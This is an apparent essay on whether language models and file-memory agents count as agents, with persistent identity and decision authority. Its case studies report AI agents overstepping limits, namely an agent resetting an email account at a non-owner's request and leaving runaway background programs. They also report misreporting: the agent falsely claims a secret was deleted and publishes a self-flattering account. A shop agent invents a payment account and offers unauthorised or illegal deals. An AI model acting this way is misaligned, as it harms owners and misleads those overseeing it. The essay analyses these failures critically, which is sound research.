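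Candidates for the model's beliefs are fairly easy to suggest. For example, the network's internal activity might encode the fact that the friend is relying on the man. Finding a candidate for its desires is harder. The objective that developers used in training is a poor one, because nothing calculates it while the model is answering and because, as Ward (2025) points out in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, a system that learns from a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal. The wish for good advice is the man's desire, not the model's. That leaves the tendencies that training built into the weights, such as a tendency to favour helpful answers. Davidson's favourable attitudes include urges, moral views and social conventions, so such a tendency might qualify, but only if the model is already the sort of thing that can have attitudes. Davidson himself restricted the relevant attitudes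 to humans because he thought they required linguistic competence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but that requirement no longer easily excludes machines.

We can't learn the reason for the answer from the reply, because the sentence about the friend comes after the word "Yes" and so can't have caused it. If the model had sampled "No", a different justification would have followed. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning could have caused the answer, but somebody would still have to check that it did. Human explanations aren't decisive either. Anscombe imagines the man at the pump saying that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job, and asks whether people can determine their intentions just by saying what they are.

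Asking the model "Why?" afterwards starts a new run, with the first reply as part of its input. Ward cites experiments which suggest that models have some information about themselves that they didn't get from reading about themselves, so the model may not be in the same position as a stranger who reads the transcript and guesses. In one experiment, researchers further trained models to make high-risk decisions, and the models could then describe this tendency, although the training examples never mentioned it. This somewhat resembles Anscombe's knowledge without observation, but it concerns a general tendency rather than the reason for a particular "Yes".

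### Having something at stake

Bacteria can't answer the question "Why?", yet many people who write about agency count them as agents. Barandiaran and Almendros use the bacterium to set a standard that doesn't depend on giving reasons. It has three conditions, which they take to be necessary and sufficient for agency:

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A bacterium's metabolism builds the membrane that encloses it.
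- Normativity: the system's need to keep itself going sets standards of success and failure for it. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whatever anybody else thinks.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its interaction with its surroundings, which it regulates by its own standards. The bacterium swims towards the sugar. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the patient benefits from the movement but doesn't perform it.

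On this view, an agent doesn't need a metabolism. A person's habits can also form a network that keeps itself going, so that someone who identifies as a philosopher works hard to write good philosophy.

The language model fails the condition of individuality because people build and maintain it, and answering a prompt does nothing to keep it in existence. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the numbers passing through the network, the weights that transform them, or the hardware. The model fails normativity because its standards come from a measure of error that its developers chose, and nothing happens to it if the man loses his friend. It only partly fails interactional asymmetry. The prompt starts the process, but each word the model produces changes what is likely to follow, so the model influences its own course, unlike a falling rock.

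Barandiaran and Almendros also argue that a model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look for them. This is no longer true, since models that reason at length often correct themselves partway through a reply. But the standard they apply still comes from training, so the argument that the standard is not the model's own still holds.

A functionalist would ask why self-maintenance matters. Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects, not by what they are made of. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models can comfortably count as agents on one version of this view, which treats thinking as drawing inferences from representations of the world. For example, a model can read that it will rain and infer that an umbrella would be useful. But they object that such views are too liberal, because they fail to distinguish reaching for a bicycle from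 being pushed towards it by the wind. A functionalist can explain that difference by saying that the reaching results from a belief and a desire, while the push does not.

The three conditions may well describe what distinguishes living things, but they are much less helpful in a dispute about harm. Bacteria meet them, yet nobody holds bacteria responsible. A program that defrauded pensioners for months would not meet them if someone else paid for its electricity.

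Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They argue that current systems lack even basic agency because those systems pursue objectives that people gave them. But bacteria didn't choose to pursue survival either. They also compare AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. This comparison seems to weaken their argument, because people who grow up under oppression still act, even if they aren't fully autonomous.

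### An individual history

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a threshold definition that requires neither life nor consciousness. They begin with the idea that an agent is something that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent always depends on three factors:

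- its accessible history: what it has learned and achieved as an individual;
- its adaptive repertoire: the ways in which it can interact with its surroundings, which it can extend;
- its external environment.

These factors must shape both the agent's goals and its actions, which must in turn change the factors. For example, a capuchin monkey that wants food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and may then form a new goal of cracking open whatever it finds. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil allow the first goals to come from outside, whether from a programmer or, metaphorically, from mother nature.

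The bare model has no accessible history, since the man with the concert ticket gets the same model however many people it has already advised. Its weights hold the results of a long training, but every copy has the same weights, so they are more like what a species inherits than what one animal has learned. Its repertoire consists of producing text. A prompt can extend this a little. For example, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe teaching multiplication to a model not trained on it, by telling it to add A to itself B times. The new skill is lost when the reply ends, and so is any goal the model might have formed while producing it.

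Dennett's intentional stance gives a more favourable result. It added very little for the thermostat, but no simple rule would predict a language model's behaviour nearly as well. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that reading an essay of 1,750 tokens and writing a summary of 250 takes GPT-3 about 350 trillion arithmetical operations. Doing these by hand at ten seconds each, 40 hours a week, would take about 500 million years. It takes a moment to suppose that the model "wants" to help the man and "believes" that the friend is relying on him, and this predicts a good deal about the reply.

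Ward's condition for agency builds on this approach. A system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it as having beliefs and goals, which Ward regards as much the same as adapting robustly, in many environments, to achieve coherent goals. Because the definition is graded, a bare model can have some agency without any history. It counts as less of an agent because language models sometimes change their answers in response to irrelevant features of the prompt. If the advice about Saturday changed with the punctuation, attributing beliefs and goals to the model would be a poor way to predict that advice.

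Severe amnesia poses another difficulty for van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's definition. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to regain the agency he has lost. But a man who reads a note and drives across town is surely acting, even if he forgets the trip by evening. He has lost the ability to carry out long projects without help, but he still has the memories and character he formed before his injury. Those are his alone, so the example doesn't refute van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's definition. It does suggest that they have described what it takes to be a particular agent over time, and that a single action may take less.

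### Meaning and commitment

Joseph Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* starts from what words mean to whoever produces them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, in which an agent's actions express commitments that it can answer for.
2. Commitment-bearing agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action, which is the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
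3. Agency of this kind constitutes free will in the sense that matters for moral responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems, a class that includes most language models, lack intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action, and so lack free will in this sense.
5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

"Intentionality" here means being about something, as a thought or a sentence is. It is intrinsic if the system has it regardless of anyone's interpretation. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought about a dog, and is mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer that shows 22°C has only derived intentionality, because its display is about the temperature only for the people who made it or read it. If the display is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake. Barandiaran and Almendros also attribute derived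 intentionality to language models. The models get it from their training texts, which got it from the people who wrote them.

The conclusion follows without the premise about free will, so readers can assess the argument without a theory of free will. The conclusion is also narrower than the claim that language models aren't agents. A cat can push a glass off a table without being morally responsible for breaking it.

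In defending the fourth premise, Keshet argues that the randomness of sampling introduces indeterminacy but not authorship. The same prompt can produce "Yes" on one occasion and "No" on another, which may look like choosing between alternatives. Keshet is surely right that this isn't authorship, just as a roulette wheel doesn't choose its numbers, but the point only defeats a weak argument for agency. The network has already given "Yes" a probability of 73 per cent before the token is drawn. If anything in the model amounts to weighing the friend's needs against the concert, it happens in the calculation of that probability, which would be the same if an operator removed the sampling by setting the model always to take the top token.

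The fourth premise therefore depends mainly on the claim about meaning, for which Keshet draws on two older arguments. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sits in a room and follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The person gives good answers without understanding them. Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem is that symbols defined only by other symbols never connect with the world. Keshet accepts that many models now process images and sound as well, but argues that text still dominates what they produce. That is a claim about current engineering, which may change. Barandiaran and Almendros reply to Searle that the person in the room would have to live and die a few million times to produce even one symbol by GPT-3's method, so we shouldn't necessarily trust our intuitions about the room on that scale. This weakens Searle's example, but it doesn't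 show that the model understands anything.

Keshet replies to Dennett's intentional stance that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it, but doesn't make those beliefs meaningful to the system. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to base blame on that stance. Keshet's reply to functionalism is weaker. Keshet objects that systems with equivalent inputs and outputs may differ in whether their states mean anything to them, but functionalists also care about how internal states cause one another. Keshet adds that no functional organisation is enough without intrinsic meaning, a claim that functionalists deny.

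In another of Keshet's examples, a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two statements or treat either as authoritative. People are inconsistent too, but a friend can remind them of what they said last week, whereas the bare model has no memory of earlier exchanges. If a user puts both statements into one prompt, a current model can usually make a sensible attempt to reconcile them. It is less clear whether the model would then be committed to the result, since it retains nothing of it after the reply ends.

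### "It only predicts the next word"

A language model learns to predict the next word in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's probabilities differ from the training text. In later stages, the model generates replies, people or other models score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. After that, a probability of 73 per cent for "Yes" is no longer an estimate of how often human writers would put "Yes" there. People who dismiss all talk of a model's reasons often say that it only predicts the next word, but this is a fair description only of pre-training. Keshet's account of training leaves out the later stages and states that sampling takes place only after training is over.

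In an example from Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe, that the detective corrects a mismatch by changing his list, while the shopper corrects it by changing what is in the basket. Pre-training resembles the detective's work because it changes the weights to fit the text. When the finished model writes a reply, there is no text yet for it to fit, and its probabilities help determine what the text will be. This is closer to the shopper's position, although the shopper can put a wrong item back on the shelf, whereas the model can't delete a word and can only add a correction.

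Even an accurate description of the mechanism wouldn't rule out reasons. The man at the pump is moving his arm up and down, and he is also poisoning a household. Anyone who says he is *only* moving his arm has to show that the wider description is false. Likewise, anyone who says a model only calculates probabilities has to show that nothing in the calculation functions as a reason. Failing to rule out reasons doesn't prove that they are present.

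Experiments on a model's internal activity could provide better evidence. Suppose researchers found a pattern that appeared whenever the prompt implied that somebody was relying on the user. They could suppress that pattern, leave the prompt unchanged, and see whether "Yes" became less likely. If it did, the pattern would be one cause of the answer, as Davidson's account requires. If nothing changed, the model would be like the gym-goer who has one reason to exercise but exercises for another. Ward surveys work that looks for beliefs, intentions, causal understanding, and representations of space and time in language models, and finds the evidence for their personhood "surprisingly inconclusive".

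More conclusive experiments might not end the disagreement. Someone who thinks a belief is an internal state with the right causes and effects would accept a positive result as evidence of belief. Keshet could accept every measurement and still say the pattern is about the friend only for the researchers who interpret it. Two informed judges could therefore have complete access to the weights and still disagree, so intrinsic intentionality does badly on the test of precision.

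### What memory and tools would change

Some of the bare model's failures come from its having so little equipment, and others would remain however much an engineer added.

| What the bare model lacks | Would memory and tools supply it? |
|---|---|
| Individuality | No. Other people would still build and maintain the system. |
| Norms of its own | No. Its standards would still come from training and instructions. |
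| Full interactional asymmetry | Partly. It could start new steps without a new prompt. |
| Accessible history | Yes, if its records shape what it does later. |
| Adaptive repertoire | Yes, if it can also learn or make new tools. |
| Goals that it forms itself | Probably, if its plans change with its history. |
| Intrinsic intentionality | No, on Keshet's account. |
| Self-attributed action | Disputed. It could identify its past outputs, but Keshet also requires it to endorse them. |

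Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil examine two systems that each have part of what the bare model lacks. Coscientist is a version of GPT-4 with tools for searching the web, reading technical documentation, running code and operating laboratory equipment. When a chemist asks for a reaction, it looks up the method, calculates the quantities and runs the experiment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't count it as an agent, because its tools are fixed and it starts afresh after each experiment. The other system is a simulated town whose inhabitants run on ChatGPT and keep a record of what happens to them. After its developers prompted one character to organise a Valentine's party, she invited nine others, some of whom invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters may be genuine agents within the simulation, though the developers disclaim genuine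 agency.

They suggest that a system with tools like Coscientist's, a lasting record like that of the simulated characters, and the ability to extend its own repertoire should count as a potential agent. Many current AI agents have all of these, at least in a basic form, since they keep notes between sessions and write new tools for themselves as code. By this definition, these systems have a reasonable claim to be agents, though Barandiaran and Almendros would still say they lack individuality and norms of their own. An AI agent that earned money and paid for its own servers would come closer to meeting those conditions, because its continued existence would depend partly on what it did.

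## Agents with files for memory: does stored text count as persistent state?

A bare language model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. To compensate, engineers have the harness save text to files and later put that text back into the model's input. Whether the resulting system has persistent state depends on whether the files are part of the agent and on what has to persist.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents of this kind in unusual detail. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, gave them tasks and tried to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights, while Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An owner configured each agent, which had its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage. The agents could run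 commands, install software, send email and post on Discord, a chat service.

### How file memory works

OpenClaw keeps an agent's memory in ordinary text files. On every turn, the harness copies several of them into the model's input. These contain the agent's operating instructions, its persona and tone, its name, facts about its user, notes on its tools, and a checklist for periodic check-ins. The harness adds a file of long-term notes only in private sessions, not in group chats. The agent also keeps a daily log, which it is instructed to read at the start of a session, and can search for older notes with a tool. Before compressing a conversation that has become too long for the model's input, the harness prompts the model to save anything important.

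Suppose an owner tells an agent on Monday that he likes short emails. The model outputs a request to add a line to a file, and the harness adds it. On Tuesday the harness puts that line into the input, and the model drafts a shorter email than it otherwise would have. The model's weights are the same on both days.

The agents could rewrite all these files, including their own operating instructions, whereas a thermostat can't turn its own dial. So if a dial setting counts as persistent state, it would be odd to exclude these files. The state belongs to the AI agent as a whole, not to the model.

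Bent would probably count stored text as persistent state. Bent's state-awareness requirement is that a system maintain and update a representation of its environment that influences its decisions and persists between interactions. A system that keeps notes about a user's preferences can meet this requirement. Bent also grades agents on "temporal coherence", which requires a system to update and combine its memories as well as store them. A personal assistant that remembers preferences across conversations gets an intermediate grade, and so does a robotic vacuum cleaner that stores a map of the house.

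But Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case, since the verdict depends on the system's design. Shapira and colleagues, for example, found OpenClaw's memory from one session to the next "fairly unreliable". A stored note has no effect if the harness doesn't load it or the model ignores it.

### Acting without a prompt

OpenClaw can start an agent without a message from a person in two ways. The first is a "heartbeat", in which the harness prompts the model, every 30 minutes by default, to go through its checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. The second is a scheduled task, such as sending a briefing at seven every morning. Together with the files, these triggers would let an agent pursue a goal for days. It could write a to-do list into its checklist, complete an item at each heartbeat, and add new items as it found them.

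Shapira and colleagues were surprised that the agents rarely or never did this. People started most of what the agents did, and even Ash, which had instructions to act autonomously, kept asking for more detailed instructions. This was partly due to technical faults, as scheduled tasks often failed to run. But after an upgrade fixed some of the faults, the agents still didn't do this unless someone explicitly told them to. There were occasional exceptions. One agent set up an email service over several hours, researching providers and correcting its own mistakes. These results come from two models in an early version of one harness, so they don't show that file memory can't support more initiative.

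Shapira and colleagues, who include Reuth Mirsky, place the agents at level two of Mirsky's autonomy scale, which runs from zero (no autonomy) to five (full autonomy). A level-two agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks by itself. A level-three agent can also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand over to a person. The agents took actions suited to level four, such as changing their own configuration, but had only a level-two understanding of what they were doing.

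This placement is a judgement, and some of the evidence counts against it. After Doug criticised Mira for moving a file at a researcher's request, Mira asked their owner how cautious to be in future. That is close to the handover that level three requires, but Mira asked only after moving the file.

### The secret and the email client

A researcher called Natalie asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret from its owner, Chris. Ash agreed, but then revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was, and Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for alternatives and eventually proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. Natalie approved, and Ash reset the account after checking with her again and getting a second approval.

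The reset removed the email setup on Ash's machine, so Ash could no longer use its email, but the secret was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website, where Chris could see it. Ash nevertheless reported that it had deleted the secret. Chris had to reinstall the software by hand. The next day he asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash published a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, presenting the episode as proof that it could refuse harmful requests even from people in authority.

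Ash asked for confirmation before doing something drastic, but it asked the wrong person. Shapira and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes each. One of Ash's files identified its user, but that evidently wasn't enough to make Ash consult him.

Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault but leave the question open. They suggest five candidates: Natalie, who made the request; Ash, which carried it out; Chris, who hadn't set up access controls; the harness developers, who allowed unrestricted commands; and the model provider, who trained the model in a way that made it give in to this kind of pressure. They say they use "responsibility" only for the accountability of people and institutions, which fits poorly with including Ash. All five are causally responsible,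 since each was probably necessary for the reset. Moral and legal responsibility are harder to assign, partly because it isn't clear what "Ash" refers to.

### Information, goals and identity

Three things might have to persist in an agent: information, goals, and an identity to which its past acts belong. Files are best at supplying information, although it may be false. If Ash had noted in its log that the secret was gone, every later session that read the log would have started from that mistake.

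Files can also store a statement of a goal, but the statement has no effect unless the model acts on it. In another of the cases, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied again each time somebody new addressed it. By contrast, some agents met a brief request by starting a background program with no stopping condition, then reported success and moved on. The program could keep serving the request long after anyone wanted it to.

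An agent's identity is even harder to store in a file. OpenClaw has a file for the agent's name and self-description, but an agent can't tell from a name which past acts were its own. One agent had all the information it needed about what it had said in a shared channel, but when it read its earlier messages, it took them for those of a second copy of itself. It then began posting its source code so that the two could compare.

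### The case against treating these systems as normal agents

Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* that memory files don't solve the problem of identity. They think an agent has to meet four conditions before it makes sense to ask whether it plans or reasons. An observer must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings and from other agents. It must stay the same agent within a session, and it must also stay the same agent from one session to another. Its descriptions and actions must not contradict one another.

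They say these conditions are hard to meet because the language model is stateless, partly random in its output and sensitive to small changes in wording. They add that everything reaches the model as text, which makes it hard to separate the agent from descriptions of its environment.

On one view, memory is "just another form of context" because the model doesn't learn from the files and only takes in more text with each query. Memory can also make it harder to say how many agents there are. Two agents that run on the same model and share some of their files might instead be two views of one system. A single agent can also switch between sets of files.

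The model is stateless, but the whole system may not be. Perrier and Bennett accept that a corporation persists because of stable legal practices, even though it has no body. An AI agent might persist in a similar way if people had settled practices for keeping, backing up and changing its files. Randomness isn't decisive either, since an operator can largely remove it.

Sensitivity to wording is a better argument. Perrier and Bennett point out that a person persists however others describe them, whereas an AI agent's description helps make it what it is. Rewriting a few sentences in an agent's persona file may change how it behaves everywhere. Researchers can test how much it changes, and Perrier and Bennett agree that how much these problems matter is largely an empirical question.

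### Measuring whether it is the same agent

They propose a set of tests in a second paper, *Agent Identity Evals* (2025). It defines an agent's identity over some period as the set of its attributes that change by no more than a chosen amount during that period. An agent therefore tends to have less identity over a year than over an hour. There are five scores:

- identifiability: how often the agent, started repeatedly from the same instructions, describes itself as those instructions do;
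- continuity: how often it correctly uses information from earlier in the session, such as an ID number it received three steps before;
- consistency: how often its answers agree when the tester rephrases a question;
- persistence: how similar its accounts of itself and its goals are from one session to the next;
- recovery: how far it returns to its original state when someone corrects it after a disturbance.

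The formula for persistence is:

P = (1/(D − 1)) · Σ max(0, 1 − d(F_t, F_{t+1}) / (d_max + ε)), summing over t from 1 to D − 1

D is the number of sessions, F_t is the agent's account of itself in session t, and d is the distance between two accounts, which a program calculates from their wording or meaning. d_max is the largest distance between any two accounts, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

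Because the score is divided by d_max, an agent that slightly rephrases its account of itself can get the same score as one that changes it beyond recognition. Suppose the account shifts by 0.01 between the first and second sessions and by another 0.01 between the second and third, so that the first and third are 0.02 apart. Each shift is half the maximum, and the score is about 0.5. The score is also about 0.5 if each shift is 0.4 and the first and third accounts are 0.8 apart.

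Perrier and Bennett tested the scores in five small experiments with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that is weak by current standards. Identifiability was zero in all five because the name and role the agent gave didn't match its assigned ones closely enough, though the researchers concede that their criterion may have been too strict. The other scores were a mix of zeros and ones. In one experiment, the agent scored perfectly on persistence both with and without a system for retrieving memories, but it made worse plans with the system. The scores therefore weren't a simple guide to how well the agent worked.

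A better formula would still only measure likeness. A perfect copy of an agent would give the same account of itself as the original, yet there would be two agents. Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity (being exactly alike) from numerical identity (being one and the same thing). Blame depends on numerical identity, which is why we don't blame one identical twin for what the other did.

### What is the agent?

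In a 2025 paper, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers asks what the "one and the same thing" could be. According to the Simons Foundation's abstract of his talk of the same name, we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. These are roughly states that fit the system's behaviour as beliefs and desires would, whether or not it has a mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Chalmers looks for something that actually processes the inputs and outputs, lasts through a conversation, is coherent, has the quasi-beliefs it appears to have, and forms a single system.

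Chalmers rejects the model, defined by its weights, as the interlocutor because it is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. He also rejects the hardware, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once. A third candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world. It would be strange to conclude that a customer has no cart, or a different one for each machine.

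Some services switch between models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a series of virtual instances that each take over the conversation so far from the one before. Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks the persisting interlocutor is an illusion, because successive steps share only the transcript and similar weights, which is too little to make them stages of one individual.

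Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks the model's attention calculations, which carry information forward from every earlier token. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the step after the first 100 tokens draws on 64,000 such connections (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens), each of which carries 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the virtual instance is a stronger candidate than the thread. The connections do carry a lot of information, but anyone with the weights and the transcript could recalculate them. They also don't extend beyond the conversation. Between sessions, an OpenClaw agent has only its files, so this reply doesn't help show that a single Ash existed for two weeks.

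Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the view that the individual is a persona, a stable character that the model adopts. One version of this view counts a separate persona in each conversation, and the other counts a persona once for the whole model. In support, they cite experiments in which further training on insecure code made models behave in a broadly "evil" way in unrelated conversations. Researchers have also found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to character traits. A persona can therefore have a basis inside the model, beyond a name stored in a file.

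Which candidate we choose affects whether the thing that reset the email client one day is the same thing that wrote about it the next.

| What "Ash" refers to | Did the same thing do both? |
|---|---|
| The weights | Yes, but Flux, Jarvis and Quinn had the same weights, so they would be the same thing too. |
| The hardware running the model | Only if the same chips happened to do the work. |
| The virtual instance | Only if both took place in one conversation with one model. |
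| The thread | Only if the context passed from one to the other. |
| The persona | Yes, if the character stayed the same. |
| The model plus its files | Yes, as long as the owner kept both. |

The last option best fits how the researchers dealt with Ash, since they expected it to know on Tuesday what it had done on Monday. But an owner can replace either the model or the files. If Chris had kept the files and switched the model from Kimi to Claude, the resulting agent would have had Ash's name and notes but different tendencies. No technical fact determines whether it would still have been Ash. *The Artificial Self* treats the identities that AI systems adopt as partly a result of design choices, which seems right here.

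Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and neglects phenomenology, or what experience is like. That may be a serious omission from a theory of minds, but it matters less to Chris, who wants to know what reset his email client and whether it will do so again.

### Amnesia and copying

Suppose an office worker deletes a colleague's mailbox on Monday, and an accident on Tuesday destroys her memory of the week. She acted on Monday, and she can still act on Wednesday. But she has lost some of her answerability, the ability to give her reasons for what she did and respond to criticism of them. Her colleagues can still show her the records, and she can apologise and pay for the damage. She probably also has the same habits as before, so it makes sense to ask her to be more careful.

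Suppose Chris had deleted Ash's notes and logs after the reset and started a new session. Ash could still have sent messages and run commands, so if it was an agent before, it would still have been one. It would have lost any unfinished project it hadn't recorded elsewhere. Its tendencies come from the weights and the instruction files, so they would have remained, and Ash might well have made the same mistake again.

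An action therefore requires memory only for as long as it takes. Anscombe's man at the pump has to remember what he is doing until he has finished. To carry out the reset, Ash had to keep track of the request and the tools it had tried, but not what it had done the week before. An agent needs state that persists across sessions for long projects, but it can be an agent without it.

Copying raises a different problem. Suppose Chris had copied all of Ash's files to a second machine the day after the reset and run the same model there. Both agents could act, and both would have notes about resetting the email client, so if an act belongs to whoever remembers it, both did it. But they are separate agents, because one may later send an email that the other has no record of, and two different things can't both be identical to the original Ash. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) makes a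 similar distinction about welfare: two systems can have the same "functional self" and still be separate candidates for moral concern. Derek Parfit, who discussed imaginary cases of people dividing in two, concluded that psychological continuity matters more than identity, but that doesn't settle which copy is responsible for the reset.

An owner could also restore an agent from a backup made before it did something wrong. The restored agent would have the same name, persona and tendencies, but no record of the act. *The Artificial Self* describes a related weakness in negotiations: if an AI resists, the other side can return to an earlier point in the conversation and use what it has learned, while the AI has no memory of the first attempt.

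An agent that loses its memory or is copied can still act, but it becomes hard to hold answerable for its past. If answerability depended on the memory files, an owner could double it by copying a folder or end it by deleting one. The files are also poor evidence, because the agent can rewrite them and may have recorded something false to begin with. The log of an agent's tool calls is a better source, and Perrier and Bennett say it can provide a partial audit trail. To be reliable, the log must be stored where neither the agent nor its owner can edit it. It could then show that a command from Ash's machine reset the email client, and whose request came before it, no matter how many copies of Ash existed by then.

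## A shop run by a language model: what it is to have decision authority

Ash was able to reset its email account, but it didn't have its owner's permission. In contrast, Anthropic deliberately handed decisions to an AI agent at a small shop in its San Francisco office, which helps separate the different senses of "decision authority".

Anthropic's June 2025 report *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. They told the model in its instructions that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They nicknamed the agent Claudius.

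Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could search the web, keep notes, chat with customers on Slack and change prices at the checkout. It couldn't stock the fridge itself, so people from Andon Labs did that for an hourly fee. Its email tool couldn't send real emails, and its orders went to the same people, who played the wholesaler without telling the model.

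### What happened to the money

The shop lost money, most steeply on metal cubes. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too, Claudius bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid. It often quoted prices without doing any research. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

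Employees also talked Claudius into discounts. When one asked why it gave Anthropic employees 25 per cent off when they were 99 per cent of its customers, Claudius agreed with the criticism and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It did some things reasonably well, such as finding suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk and refusing orders for sensitive items. At the end of March, it invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

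A second report from December, also called *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much better business. Anthropic had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added software for keeping track of customers, a display of what each item had cost, and a proper web browser. It also instructed Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. The shop largely stopped having weeks with a loss, and it opened branches in New York and London.

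Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite its chief executive. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made many changes over the same few months, while customers were getting tired of haggling.

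### Ability, permission and power

A system has decision authority in the first sense if it can choose among options and its choice affects what happens. It has authority in the second sense if somebody entitled to permit the choice has permitted it. It has authority in the third sense if it has the legal power to change another person's rights and duties, for example by committing a company to pay for something.

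In two incidents from the second phase, the shop's agents were willing to make deals that they had no authority to make or that were illegal. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to recruit that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum. In the second incident, an engineer suggested a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents each, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. Both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 law that bans such contracts.

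| Decision | Could the agents make it? | Did they have permission? | Would it commit the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the price of a drink | Yes | Yes | Probably, once somebody bought the drink |
| Buying stock in the second phase | They could choose the goods but not pay | Only with a person's approval | Only once a person had made the purchase |
| Hiring a security officer | They could make an offer | No | Probably not |
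| Fixing the price of onions | They could propose terms | Nobody had forbidden it | No, because the contract was illegal |

If decision authority is a condition of agency, only the first sense, ability, is plausible. An embezzler clearly acts in moving the company's money, despite having no permission to move it. Questions about permission and legal power should come later, because permission matters to the principal, who wants to know whether to complain, and legal power matters to outsiders, who want to know whether they can enforce a deal.

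### One order of tungsten cubes

Lawyers have rules for the third sense. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, takes them from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American common law. Agency is a relationship in which a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An agent has *actual* authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. It has *apparent* authority when an outsider reasonably believes, based on something the principal said or did, that it has the principal's authority.

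Suppose Anthropic had hired a human shopkeeper and told her to stock popular products and to ask before spending more than $500 on one order. She orders $400 worth of tungsten cubes from a metal dealer. She has actual authority to place the order, so Anthropic has to pay, even if the cubes sell at a loss.

The next month she orders $2,000 worth without asking, which goes beyond her actual authority. But the company has given her the title of shop manager and paid for her earlier orders, and the dealer doesn't know about the limit. She therefore has apparent authority, and the company has to pay the dealer, though it may be able to recover its loss from her. If the company had told the dealer about the limit, it could refuse to pay. The shopkeeper can't create apparent authority just by telling the dealer that she is in charge.

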